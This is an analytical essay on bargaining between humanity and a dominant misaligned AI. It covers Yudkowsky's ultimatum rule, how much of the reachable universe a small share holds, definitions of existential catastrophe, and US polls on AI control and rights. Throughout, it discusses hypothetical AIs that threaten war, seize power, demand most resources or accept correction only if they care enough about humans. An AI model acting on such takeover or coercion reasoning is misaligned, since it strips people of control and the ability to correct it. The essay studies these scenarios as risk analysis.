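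Refusing every unfair offer has a different problem, because two players who disagreed only slightly about what was fair would both leave with nothing. In a 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. In *Ultimatum Game* (2016), he turned this principle into a rule for how often to accept unfair offers.

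Suppose the players are dividing 100 and a fair split is 50 each. If the proposer offers 20 and asks to keep 80, the other player should accept with a probability just under 50/80, or 0.625. The proposer can then expect slightly less than 50, so demanding 80 gains nothing. Yudkowsky's formula raises 50/80 to the power of 1.01, which gives a probability of 0.622 and leaves the proposer with about 49.8 on average. An offer of 40 succeeds 83 percent of the time, and an offer of 10 succeeds 55 percent of the time.

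The rule leaves a player worse off if it fails to change the offer. Always accepting an offer of 20 yields 20, but following the rule yields only 12.4 on average. In a negotiation over the future, refusal might destroy both humans and the AI. If so, following the rule after an offer of 20 percent would carry a 38 percent chance of human extinction.

For people who value all resources equally, that risk could be worth taking if the policy had more than about a 20 percent chance of raising the offer from 20 to 50 percent. For easily satisfied people, whose values follow the steep curve, 20 percent of the future is already worth almost as much as half of it. They would be risking nearly everything they value for a small gain, so the policy would need a better than 99.999 percent chance of success.

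The policy can work only if the AI learns of it, and believes it, before making an offer. In Yudkowsky's analysis, the players can predict each other, for instance by simulating each other. Humans negotiating once with a dominant AI could not build a reputation by refusing earlier offers. The AI might predict their behavior well from other evidence, but it could also predict that they would give in, since refusing an offer already made only leaves them worse off. A parliament could pass a law requiring refusal, then repeal it when the offer arrived. A machine that retaliated automatically would be more believable, but also more dangerous if it malfunctioned.

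The AI may also have much less to lose than a proposer in the ultimatum game. In the example that opened this section, it can expect 88 percent from fighting, so the two sides are dividing only the 2 points that peace would save. If an even split of those points is fair, humans should get 11 percent of the future. If the AI offered them 10.4 percent, it would keep four-fifths of those points, so under Yudkowsky's rule humans would accept 62 percent of the time. But even if the rule worked perfectly, humans would get only 11 percent, a little more than the 10 percent they could expect from fighting.

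Yudkowsky would resist a robot that somebody had designed to reject all but the most generous offers, but would accept an "unfair" amount of grain from a field. Refusing can discourage people from building such robots, but can't change how much a field yields. An AI that threatened war only because it expected humans to give in would be like the robot, and a firm policy of refusal might remove its reason to make threats. But if the AI would attack anyway to get the resources, it would be like the field, and refusing would not deter it.

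The two sides could also disagree honestly about what is fair. Humans might think each party should get half, while the AI might think shares should reflect each side's chance of winning. If the AI offered humans 11 percent and they applied the rule with 50 percent as the fair share, they would refuse about 44 percent of the time. Yudkowsky's 2013 post assumes a "magical" definition of fairness, and the 2016 page says that nobody has derived a formal solution.

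An AI could adopt a policy of refusal too. In DiGiovanni's model, the parties come into conflict if one locks in a demand for 70 percent and the other for 50 percent, even though each knows the other's commitment. Either side may be tempted to commit early, hoping the other will adjust. If both do so before learning what the other will accept, they could end up in a war neither wanted.

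## Whether a small share of the future could still be a good future

The bargaining calculation assumes a value for a small share. It doesn't show whether people on the steep curve, who would accept a tiny share, have better values than people who value every unit of resources equally. Knowing how much there is to divide helps, because ordinary intuitions about percentages are unreliable at this scale.

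### What a billionth would contain

The expansion of space is accelerating, so nothing that leaves Earth today could reach most of the galaxies astronomers can see. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated that small self-copying probes could still reach 4.13 billion galaxies if launched at 99 percent of the speed of light, 762 million at 80 percent, and 116 million at 50 percent. With payloads of only 30 grams each, the launches would use no more than about six hours of the Sun's energy output, so an advanced civilization could realistically claim all these galaxies.

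Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives a higher figure of 20 billion galaxies, because he allows for travel at the speed of light and counts more galaxies in the same volume of space. The table uses the lower figure of 4.13 billion galaxies and an assumed 250 billion stars per galaxy, about the number in the Milky Way.

| Share of the reachable universe | Galaxies | Stars | Stars for each person now alive |
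|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 million | 10 billion billion | 1.2 billion |
| One millionth | 4,100 | 1 million billion | 120,000 |
| One billionth | 4 | 1,000 billion | 120 |

Even the steep curve describes people who want a lot. It reaches half its maximum value at a millionth of the future, so humans with those values would be only half satisfied with 4,100 galaxies. People content with the solar system would need about a million billion times less.

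### Enough for a good life

Most of what people want for themselves has steeply diminishing returns. For example, nobody can eat at a thousand restaurants a day. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the research group Forethought, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily on Earth, or beyond it if they choose. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science keeps advancing, bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is a natural paradise where animals suffer very little.

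All this would fit in one solar system. If those hundred billion people captured the Sun's whole output, each could use nearly 200 times as much energy as all of humanity uses today.

Forethought asks whether any future could be good enough to justify giving up this one for a 0.1 percent chance of it and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. The common-sense answer is no. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* poses a similar choice with a 10 percent chance of something better, the same as humans' chance of victory in most of the earlier examples.

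What a refusal implies depends on the odds. People who turn down the 0.1 percent gamble need only believe that the common-sense utopia is worth more than a thousandth of the best possible future. They must think it is worth more than a tenth to prefer it to a war with a 10 percent chance of victory and extinction otherwise, and more than half if the odds of victory are even. Someone could consistently refuse the 0.1 percent gamble and accept a war at even odds.

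There is little evidence about how people would choose. In Forethought's informal polls, people generally refused a 50 percent risk of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Forethought notes that they may simply not have wanted to die, and people might gamble differently with humanity's future than with their own lives.

The common-sense utopia also differs from a misaligned AI's offer because its inhabitants don't live next to a power that owns every other star and could take theirs too. The intuition that one solar system is enough is therefore evidence that people would give up resources, but much weaker evidence that they would give up control or security.

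### Why more might still be better

A billion people living good lives around a distant star would be just as happy whether or not others were living good lives elsewhere. It is hard to see why their happiness should count for less than anyone else's. If everyone's happiness counts equally, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value, and losing 99 percent of the resources loses 99 percent of the value.

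In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse calculate that, on this proportional view and with Ord's count of galaxies, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Someone who holds this view should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, even if losing the gamble meant extinction. If there are 10^22 star systems within reach, as they estimate, the gamble is worth roughly 10^17 times as much as the utopia. They accept that this can seem fanatical.

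A small fraction of the best possible value could still be a lot. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against imagining that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one must be barren or hollow. Even without any of its harm and pain, today's world might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that is possible.

One way to avoid the fanatical gamble is to suppose that value has a ceiling, which a common-sense utopia already comes close to. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons to doubt this. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe could make what people should do today depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens fared, which seems absurd. Such a ceiling may not avoid the gamble either. If the universe contains a great many alien civilizations, humans can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range,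 a curve that levels off is almost a straight line, so people should still treat value as proportional to resources.

A ceiling on the value that humanity itself adds would avoid this problem. But MacAskill and Moorhouse object that, on such a view, one gamble can rank above another even though it gives the universe as a whole worse prospects.

The value of a future may have an upper limit but no lower one. Ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad, even if ten times as many happy people doesn't seem ten times as good. Anyone who shares that intuition would find a settlement unacceptable if the AI filled other solar systems with suffering, even if life in ours were perfect. So even people who wanted very little for themselves would have a reason to bargain over what the AI did with its share.

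Giving an AI 99 percent of resources would lose 99 percent of the future's value only if humans would have used all of those resources equally well and the AI's use of them is worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses the possibility that the best use of resources is a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, but takes no position on whether it is. If it is, humans who put 1 percent of the universe's resources to the best use would create about ten times as much value as humans who put all of them to an ordinary use.

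The AI's share could also contain good lives. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider a world with digital minds that can get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. If these minds received 99.99 percent of all resources and humans received 0.01 percent, the outcome would be about 99.99 percent as good as possible for a total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible no matter who has it. From an ordinary human perspective, it might still be more than 90 percent as good as humans keeping everything.

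Under this compromise, humans would get about 413,000 galaxies. An AI that turned its own share into paperclips could offer them the same number. People who cared only about their own lives might be just as happy with that offer, but a total utilitarian would think almost all of the future's potential value had been lost.

### Personal wants and moral aims in the same person

Many people want a good life for themselves and also want the world to go well. *Beyond Existential Risk* represents such a person's values as *U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *x* is what she spends on herself and *y* is what she spends on moral aims. *f* levels off as *x* grows, while *g* is roughly linear. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) explains that once she is rich enough that more spending on herself adds very little, almost all her extra money goes to her moral aims, even if she cared about them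 only weakly.

She could reject a small share for the same mathematical reason, even if it satisfied all her personal wants. Suppose she cares a thousandth as much about filling a galaxy with good lives as about her personal wants. Filling four billion galaxies then matters to her four million times as much as those wants. She could live very happily under the settlement and still think that humanity had lost almost everything. To consider a tiny share 90 percent as good as the whole, she would have to care roughly 37 billion times more about her personal wants than about filling one galaxy.

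But people's moral concern might level off too. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. This is weak evidence about how people would value galaxies, but it doesn't suggest that people devote most of their wealth to moral aims once their personal wants are easy to satisfy.

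Some selfish desires never level off as a person gets more resources. She might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival. If her rivals are other humans, a settlement that shrinks everyone's share by the same proportion doesn't make her worse off, because she can outdo them with four galaxies as well as with four billion. But if she wants to be at least as rich as the AI, no small share will satisfy her.

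People with different values could also trade. In one of Forethought's examples, people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia and total utilitarians take all the other galaxies, so both groups get nearly everything they want. Humans could divide a 1 percent share the same way. The utilitarians would have almost all of humanity's 41 million galaxies, but they would have lost the other 99 percent of the universe.

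### A comfortable life with a ceiling

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov describes what life on a tiny share of the future's resources might be like. He is writing about AIs that come to dominate, with or without a deal, but a settlement could leave people in much the same position. He thinks they could live very well if the AIs cared even slightly about them. He argues that factory-farmed animals suffer because people profit from using them, whereas superintelligent AIs would have no use for humans and so no reason to exploit them. Nesov compares the AIs to people who discover a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Those people probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them took few resources and was completely safe.

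Humans would permanently lose room to grow. A person who wanted to become as capable as the strongest AIs would need far more matter than the human share could supply. The limit would also affect how long people could live. Long after the stars have burned out, a civilization will have to live on whatever it has stored, and one with a smaller store will have to shrink or end sooner.

Nesov thinks humanity would do better to delay building such AIs, perhaps for a thousand years, and keep the rest of the universe. By Ord's figures, humanity would lose only about one part in five million of the reachable universe by waiting that long.

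The expansion of space makes the ceiling less severe for humans who keep more than a few stars. According to Ord, in about 150 billion years the expansion will cut off each group of galaxies from all the others. People who wanted to stay in contact with each other after that could use only what was in their own group, including anything they had brought in earlier. The Milky Way's group has 55 galaxies. A settlement that left humans these galaxies, about one part in 360 million of the total by Ord's count, might not shorten their lives much compared with owning everything. Keeping only the Sun would restrict them far more.

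Readers of Nesov's essay questioned whether the comfortable outcome would last. One called it a fragile equilibrium, because AIs would let humans die out if they cared slightly less and share real power if they cared slightly more. Another repeated Yudkowsky's comparison that leaving Earth its sunlight would take about as small a share of an AI's resources as a few dollars would of a billionaire's wealth, yet billionaires don't give everyone a few dollars. Nesov replied that there are too many good causes for billionaires to fund them all, whereas preserving humanity would be a single, conspicuous cause that AIs could easily support.

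Nesov also acknowledged that a stingy AI could let everyone now alive die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. That would preserve a future for humanity but not for the people who had agreed to the deal, so they would need terms that protected them as individuals.

### Why percentages mislead early on

An AI that has only just become dominant doesn't yet have billions of galaxies to divide. If humans received a billionth of everything from the first day, 8.3 billion people would share 15 hectares of land. A millionth would be about 149 square kilometres, smaller than Liechtenstein.

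Bangladesh, one of the most crowded countries, has about 1,300 people per square kilometre. Housing everyone on Earth at that density would take 6.4 million square kilometres, which is about 4 percent of all land, or 6 percent excluding ice and barren ground. Farming currently uses roughly another third of the land. Better technology could reduce that, but probably not right away, so at first humans might need almost two-fifths of the Earth's land for housing and food.

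Leaving humans this much would still take very little from the AI in the long run. In an estimate for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says it would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He expects that even preserving the Earth's environment would reduce the AI's eventual resources by less than a billionth. Ord's figures support this, since a year's delay shrinks the reachable universe by about one part in five billion, and a month's delay by about one part in 60 billion.

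In a simple model, a large early share of resources can become a tiny one. Suppose an AI's industry grows in proportion to the resources it uses and doubles every year. Leaving humans half of those resources at the start would set the AI back by one doubling, or one year. Leaving them 38 percent would set it back about eight months, and it would lose around one part in seven billion of the universe. A treaty that gave humans the whole Earth and nothing else would be extremely generous in its first year, but a million years later they would have almost nothing compared with the AI. Negotiators who agreed on a percentage would therefore also have to agree on when it applied.

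Greenblatt describes cases in which an AI might lose too much by sparing humans. A very impatient AI might lose more than a millionth of what it valued by waiting a month, though it would also have less to gain from a takeover and be more open to a deal. If several AIs were racing to expand, one that fell eight months behind might lose everything to its rivals. An AI might also care slightly about people but never get around to helping them, just as human organizations often neglect their minor priorities. He guesses there is about a 70 percent chance that a dominant AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people and that this motive would keep industrial expansion from killing most of them.

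People might not accept the ways of keeping them alive that use the fewest resources. In Greenblatt's account, an AI with little concern for humans could move them into a shelter and boil the oceans. It could also scan their brains and run them as software, which might take only a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of the reachable universe would still contain about a billion stars. But many people who would accept a share that small might refuse it if they had to give up the Earth or their bodies.

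## The argument that such a settlement is itself an existential catastrophe

Humans could make a deal with a dominant AI, live well on their small share of resources, and still lose most of what they might have achieved. Researchers call a drastic and permanent loss of potential an existential catastrophe, a term that also covers human extinction. If the term applies to such a deal, giving a misaligned AI most future resources might only replace one existential catastrophe with another.

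The argument has four steps:

1. A takeover-capable AI accepts only terms about as good as victory.
2. Those terms give it most future resources for good.
3. Its use of them has little value by human standards.
4. Permanently losing most of the future's value is an existential catastrophe.

Different authors support different steps of the argument. *Beyond Existential Risk* comes close to the conclusion. It describes a misaligned superintelligence that takes power, creates a future worth almost nothing, and conserves humans as people have conserved giant pandas. The paper counts this as an existential catastrophe, although the humans in its example never agreed to a settlement. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov objects that humanity has no known rival for the galaxies within its reach and would create one by building such AIs.

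Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the main danger as the permanent, collective disempowerment of nearly all humans by one AI or many. He compares their position to chimpanzees', which have little power even though no single person rules the world. He notes that an AI could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. A treaty could therefore disempower people as thoroughly as a conquest.

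But disempowerment doesn't have to be a catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) explains that Carlsmith's argument needs a separate premise to get from disempowerment to catastrophe. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three meanings of disempowerment and argues that it could often fall well short of existential catastrophe.

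### What the definitions imply about a 1 percent share

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) originally defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom called one type of bad outcome a "shriek", in which an advanced civilization arises but achieves only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. One of his examples is a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and pursues its faulty goals.

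In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) replaced the category "shrieks" with "flawed realization". A future belongs in this category if it achieves only a small part of the value it could have had and nobody can feasibly fix it later. He judges this over the whole future, since even a civilization that expanded freely would need billions of years to reach 1 percent of the resources it could eventually obtain. People who kept 1 percent might not notice the limit for a very long time, but the settlement could still meet both conditions.

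Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith defines it as an event that drastically lowers the value of the paths human civilization could realistically take. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), Greaves prefers to define it as the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability. She measures that value relative to immediate, painless extinction. She suggests that a "large fraction" might mean 90 percent, but that 50 percent would also be reasonable.

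The table applies each definition to a permanent settlement that leaves humans 1 percent, assuming that value is proportional to resources.

| Definition | If the AI's 99 percent is worthless | If the AI fills its 99 percent with equally good lives |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2002) | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Bostrom (2013) | Catastrophe, if nobody can put it right | No catastrophe |
| Ord (2020) | Catastrophe, unless "potential" means the best future still possible and humans might recover | No catastrophe |
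| Carlsmith (2022) | Catastrophe | Unclear, because the definition refers to human civilization |
| Greaves (2023) | Catastrophe, if humans could have expected far more without the deal | No catastrophe |

The result in the last column, where humans lose just as much, follows from how "humanity" is defined. Bostrom uses the word to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, and Ord uses it in much the same way. That includes an AI built on Earth, so the result depends on how the AI uses its share, not on whether the owner is human.

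Greaves's definition also depends on when the measurement starts. Suppose that before anyone built the dangerous AI, humanity had an 80 percent chance of the best possible future and a 20 percent chance of extinction. Once the AI has a 90 percent chance of winning a war, the expected value of the future falls from 80 percent of the best possible to 10 percent. That is a loss of seven-eighths, which counts as a catastrophe if the threshold is a 50 percent loss but not if it is a 90 percent loss.

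If humans then accept a deal for 12 percent of all resources instead of fighting, the expected value rises from 10 percent to 12 percent. On this definition, the existential catastrophe was the AI's rise to dominance, and the deal slightly reduced the damage. By contrast, a deal for 1 percent would destroy nine-tenths of the remaining expected value.

Greaves gives a similar example of a dictatorship that has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow. When people discover this, they learn that a catastrophe has already happened, but the discovery isn't a second catastrophe. Likewise, a treaty with an AI that is already dominant might do little more than record what humans have lost.

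### Whether a dominant AI would insist on almost everything

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that negotiation works only when both sides gain enough from it. A predator has reason not to hunt its prey to extinction, because it depends on the prey for food. But the paper argues that an invasive species is a better comparison for AI, because developers are designing AI systems to do what people do now. A native species that loses to an invasive one ends up with a smaller role, if it survives.

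Mohseni shows that a self-interested AI that could otherwise take all resources would concede at most the fraction of its output that depends on human cooperation, plus the fraction that humans could destroy in a conflict. If the AI could produce 95 percent of its output without humans, and humans could destroy another 2 percent, they could get at most 7 percent of resources. Once the AI no longer needed human cooperation, that limit would fall to 2 percent.

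This result depends on the AI always wanting more. An AI that is easily satisfied or dislikes risk might accept far less than it could win, though the earlier calculations showed that even a modest AI may prefer force if it is almost certain to win. Mohseni argues that insatiable goals are plausible because more resources help with almost any open-ended goal, but treats the AI's insatiability as an assumption.

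An AI might also care about people to some extent. In Mohseni's model, an AI with all the bargaining power and no need for human help will still leave people as well off as they were before AI if it gives their welfare enough weight relative to its own goal. If resources are equally productive for both sides, a weight of about 73 percent is enough, however productive they become. If each unit of resources produces 100 times as much for the AI as for humans, the weight must be above 99 percent. The exact figures depend on how one measures each side's gains.

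Being as well off as before AI is a much lower standard than keeping most of the future. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* uses a similarly low standard to reach its hopeful conclusion, since it counts people as doing well if they live above subsistence. They could live that well even if the AI took every star except the Sun.

An AI that wanted few resources might still insist on control. Mohseni finds that if humans value being able to correct an AI, they end up better off than before only if it cares enough about them to accept correction. This holds even if the AI's other wants are modest. The objection that an AI may be easily satisfied is therefore strong when the dispute is over resources, but weaker when it is over whether humans can shut the AI down.

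### Whether the terms would last

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives two reasons to think that a division of the universe could be permanent. AI systems can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check later versions against the originals, so they could enforce the same rules indefinitely. Star systems may also be much easier to defend than to attack, because they are very far apart and defenders could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted.

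If settled galaxies are easy to defend, the AI might also be unable to take back the 41 million galaxies in a 1 percent share once humans had settled them. Humans would then have less need to trust the AI's promise. But the AI could still attack them on Earth before they reached those galaxies.

The two sides could also agree to revise the terms later. The same paper recommends that major treaties expire unless people renew them, and that governments temporarily ban claims on space. A settlement could adopt both ideas by dividing only the nearest galaxies and leaving the rest for a conference in a thousand years. But an AI that had grown stronger by then could demand more, so Mohseni recommends fixing the AI's future terms while humans can still halt its development.

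A slim chance of regaining the lost resources wouldn't weaken the argument much. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that people have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing. The best future remains possible, so on one reading of Ord's definition humanity has lost no potential, but she thinks the takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe. If humans kept 1 percent of the universe and had a 1 percent chance of regaining the rest, their expected share would be about 2 percent. With a 50 percent chance, it would be just over half, and the argument would be much weaker.

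The human share might be less secure than the AI's. Mohseni considers a population of AIs in which some leave resources to humans and others keep everything. If AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep, the selfish ones spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share the generous ones give away. Suppose the generous AIs leave humans 10 percent of their resources, while monitors catch half of the selfish ones and confiscate 15 percent of theirs. The expected penalty is only 7.5 percent, so the selfish AIs displace the generous ones. People would then lose the resources they had started with, which Bostrom's 2013 paper also classes as an existential catastrophe.

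### Whether the AI's share would be worthless

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, disputes that an AI takeover would destroy the future. He is responding to Bostrom's argument that preventing extinction matters far more than speeding up technology, because a civilization that spread through space could support more than 10^23 human lives. Barnett thinks this reasoning applies to an asteroid, which might leave the Earth lifeless, but that AIs that killed everyone would probably build their own civilization and spread through space. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", a disaster for the eight billion people alive today but not a loss on the astronomical scale Bostrom describes.

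Barnett is writing about how fast to develop AI, but his reasoning also makes a settlement look much better. If the main harm of a takeover is the death of eight billion people, a deal that spares them removes most of the harm, even if the AI gets nearly everything else.

Some people reply that the AIs might not be conscious, in which case nobody would be there to enjoy what they built. Bostrom gives such a future as an example of flawed realization. Barnett answers that there is no good reason to think only biological brains can produce moral value. Greaves thinks replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe if the new species is both intelligent and sentient, or even if it isn't sentient but creates large numbers of other beings with good lives.

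Another commenter on Barnett's essay, Dylan Richardson, argues that AI minds could be conscious yet very unlike ours. They might exist only in brief episodes, form one enormous mind, or feel bursts of agony that stop only when humans approve of their work. Richardson also doubts that such minds would settle on the right moral values, whereas human morality may improve as cultures change.

A misaligned AI's own consciousness wouldn't be enough to make its share valuable. If it wanted paperclips, it might run its factories with happy minds, miserable minds or no minds, whichever made the most paperclips. So Barnett's argument weakens the claim that the AI's share would be worthless, but gives little reason to expect it to be nearly as good as a human share.

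If an AI got a tenth as much value from each galaxy as humans would, a future in which it controlled 99 percent of galaxies and humans controlled the rest would be worth about 11 percent as much as one that humans controlled entirely. If it got half as much, the figure would be just over 50 percent. But if the average AI galaxy had negative value, even only about a hundredth the size of a human galaxy's positive value, the AI's share would cancel out all the value of the human share.

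Another objection, from a commenter called Denkenberger, is that Barnett's conclusion requires the two futures to be almost exactly equal in value, because even a difference of one part in a billion would be enormous at this scale. Barnett replies that preventing a takeover probably wouldn't secure human control forever. If humans would lose control later anyway, prevention gains only some extra time, which is very short by astronomical standards, and a settlement would give away less than it seems to.

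Denkenberger accepts that humans will probably lose control eventually but denies that it is certain. If 10^23 lives were at stake and the alternative were worth nothing, even a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping control permanently would be worth 100 trillion lives, over ten thousand times the number of people alive today. Anyone who multiplies tiny probabilities by huge values will find this reply hard to resist, but many people would distrust a decision based on such a calculation.

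### Whether a divided future fits the category

Someone who thinks that value levels off as resources grow can reject the argument's last step, because 1 percent of resources might then provide most of the possible value. Others reject its standard. *Democratising Risk* criticizes a "techno-utopian approach", which holds that a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value and that failing to achieve it would be an existential catastrophe. People who don't share that vision have little reason to call a comfortable life on one planet a catastrophe.

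Bostrom's 2013 paper offers other grounds for concern, quoting the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes building a better society, seeking knowledge and developing the arts. People could continue that project with 41 million galaxies and their own governments, but they would lose an important part of it if they lived in luxury under laws they could never change. On this view, control may matter more than the size of the share.

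Bostrom also warns that people could ask a perfectly reliable genie for a future that seems ideal but turns out to be dismal, because they don't yet know what is most valuable. Humans who were happy to trade away most future resources might similarly come to regret it, and a permanent settlement would leave them no way to correct the mistake.

Even people who accept the standard may find that a divided future doesn't fit it well. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule treats all OK outcomes alike. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this makes sense only if something like "Dichotomy" is true. Dichotomy is the claim that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing people do can produce much in between.

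The paper considers three defenses of Dichotomy. One is that any civilization good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value would keep improving until it achieved perhaps 90 percent. The paper replies that an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or take steps never to find out. An AI could do the same. A settlement adds an obstacle, because humans could perfect their own 1 percent without being able to improve the AI's 99 percent.

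The other two defenses rest on ideas from the previous section: that value has a ceiling, or that the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, so that only a near-perfect future is worth much. The paper points out that even if the best uses are that much better, different groups might divide the universe. If only one group put its share to the best use, the future's value could be anywhere from almost nothing to the maximum, depending on the size of that share. A settlement between humans and an AI would divide the universe in this way.

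The paper's other general objection is that someone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should usually expect a spread of outcomes, because averaging a two-peaked forecast with a smoother one fills in the gap between the peaks. The exception would be if the best futures were far better if Dichotomy were true than if it were false, and the paper finds no convincing reason to think so.

Without Dichotomy, following Maxipok can mean choosing the worse option. In the paper's example, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero but make the future 5 percent less valuable. Maxipok implies choosing the government, even though this choice lowers the future's expected value from 99 to 95 percent of what it could be.

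The rule has the same problem with settlements. Suppose humans could either fight with a 10 percent chance of winning everything or accept 12 percent of resources. If keeping 12 percent counts as a catastrophe, under Maxipok they should fight, because only victory would be OK. But if value is proportional to resources, the deal is worth more than fighting. Now suppose that keeping 1 percent is enough to be OK and the AI offers 2 percent. Under Maxipok they should accept, although fighting is worth five times as much. Maxipok gives the right answer in both cases only if the line between catastrophe and OK falls between 2 and 12 percent, which the definitions don't require.

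### Choosing a catastrophe to avoid a worse one

Bostrom writes that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened. The same reasoning can apply when the worse outcome is only likely, as with a 90 percent chance of extinction. A person who wants a good life for everyone on Earth could agree that keeping 1 percent would be an existential catastrophe and still much prefer it to those odds. Someone who values every galaxy equally could also call it an existential catastrophe, but should refuse the deal.

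The argument is a much clearer guide before an AI becomes dominant than afterwards. In the example used for Greaves's definition, the AI's rise reduced the expected value of the future by 70 percentage points, from 80 to 10, and the deal recovered 2 points. On those numbers, preventing the AI from becoming dominant is worth 35 times as much as getting good terms afterwards. Mohseni suggests tracking how much AI systems still depend on human labor, chips and power, and preserving people's ability to penalize them if bargaining fails.

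How long to delay AI for this purpose is a harder question. Nesov, who would wait a thousand years, argues that a world able to coordinate such a pause could probably also prevent the other disasters people might cause in the meantime. Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He estimates that faster medical progress might have saved nearly a billion of the people who would die during that decade.

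Bostrom raised a similar difficulty in 2002. If a desirable future must include as many of the people alive today as possible, then a delay long enough for almost all of them to die would be an existential catastrophe. He left open whether to define "desirable" that way.

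## What the public says about AI autonomy, rights and power

The bargaining formula takes people's values as given, and polls are the most direct evidence of those values. Americans have mostly told pollsters that they don't want AI systems to make final decisions or to have political rights or independence. But those pollsters didn't ask what people would concede to an AI that could probably take these things anyway.

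### Who gets the final say

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 US adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. As Teslo reported in *Building an unpopular world* (2026), 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 percent had a negative view of a future run by AI, and 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. In the same poll, 45 percent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist.

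These were meant to be the good outcomes, without a lost war or extinction. Respondents also opposed a world without work by 65 percent to 20, with 15 percent unsure. An AI that ran every factory and paid everyone a generous income would therefore offer most of them two things they didn't want.

If the same people answered every question, at least 8 percent viewed an AI-run future negatively but didn't reject living in it. Some of them may have been unsure, but others may have been willing to tolerate a world they disliked, as a settlement would require. At least 14 percent rejected living under superintelligent AI but didn't want to rule out such systems altogether, perhaps because they would accept them under human control.

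People are just as reluctant to let AI make much smaller decisions. A Rutgers-led team surveyed 5,154 US adults online between July 5 and August 1, 2026. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who goes first for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 percent wanted no AI involved. 34 percent would let AI assist with hiring, and 26 percent with parole. The respondents were not a random sample, but the researchers used quotas and reweighted the answers to match the US population.

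Doubts about the competence of today's AI may be only part of why people oppose putting AI in charge. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025. About 22 percent agreed that generative AI systems "can make the right decisions without human supervision", and 53 percent disagreed. But when Blue Rose asked about superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any person, most people still didn't want it in charge, so opposition may not fade as the systems improve. They may have doubted its values. In the October survey, only 20 percent thought generative AI could tell right from wrong.

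Whether people want to stop AI seems to depend on the options they are given. In the Blue Rose poll, 58 percent would push a button to stop AI from advancing. But according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans polled in September 2026 wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. Both results could be right, because someone who wants slower progress might still press a stop button if that were the only option. The button would also leave existing AI in place, and fairly few people object to AI as such. About a quarter of the respondents to Eom and colleagues agreed that creating it is wrong regardless of the benefits, while half disagreed. Superintelligence is less popular. In a study covered by Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, more than half of US voters opposed companies building it.

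People also care which humans decide. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned for an organization that former congressional candidate Alex Bores had just launched. Voters of both parties wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI development. A deal signed by one AI company might therefore anger even people who find its terms acceptable.

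### Rights for an AI that can feel

Blue Rose found that 72 percent opposed legal rights for AI. In the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey by the nonprofit Sentience Institute, 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings such as pleasure and pain.

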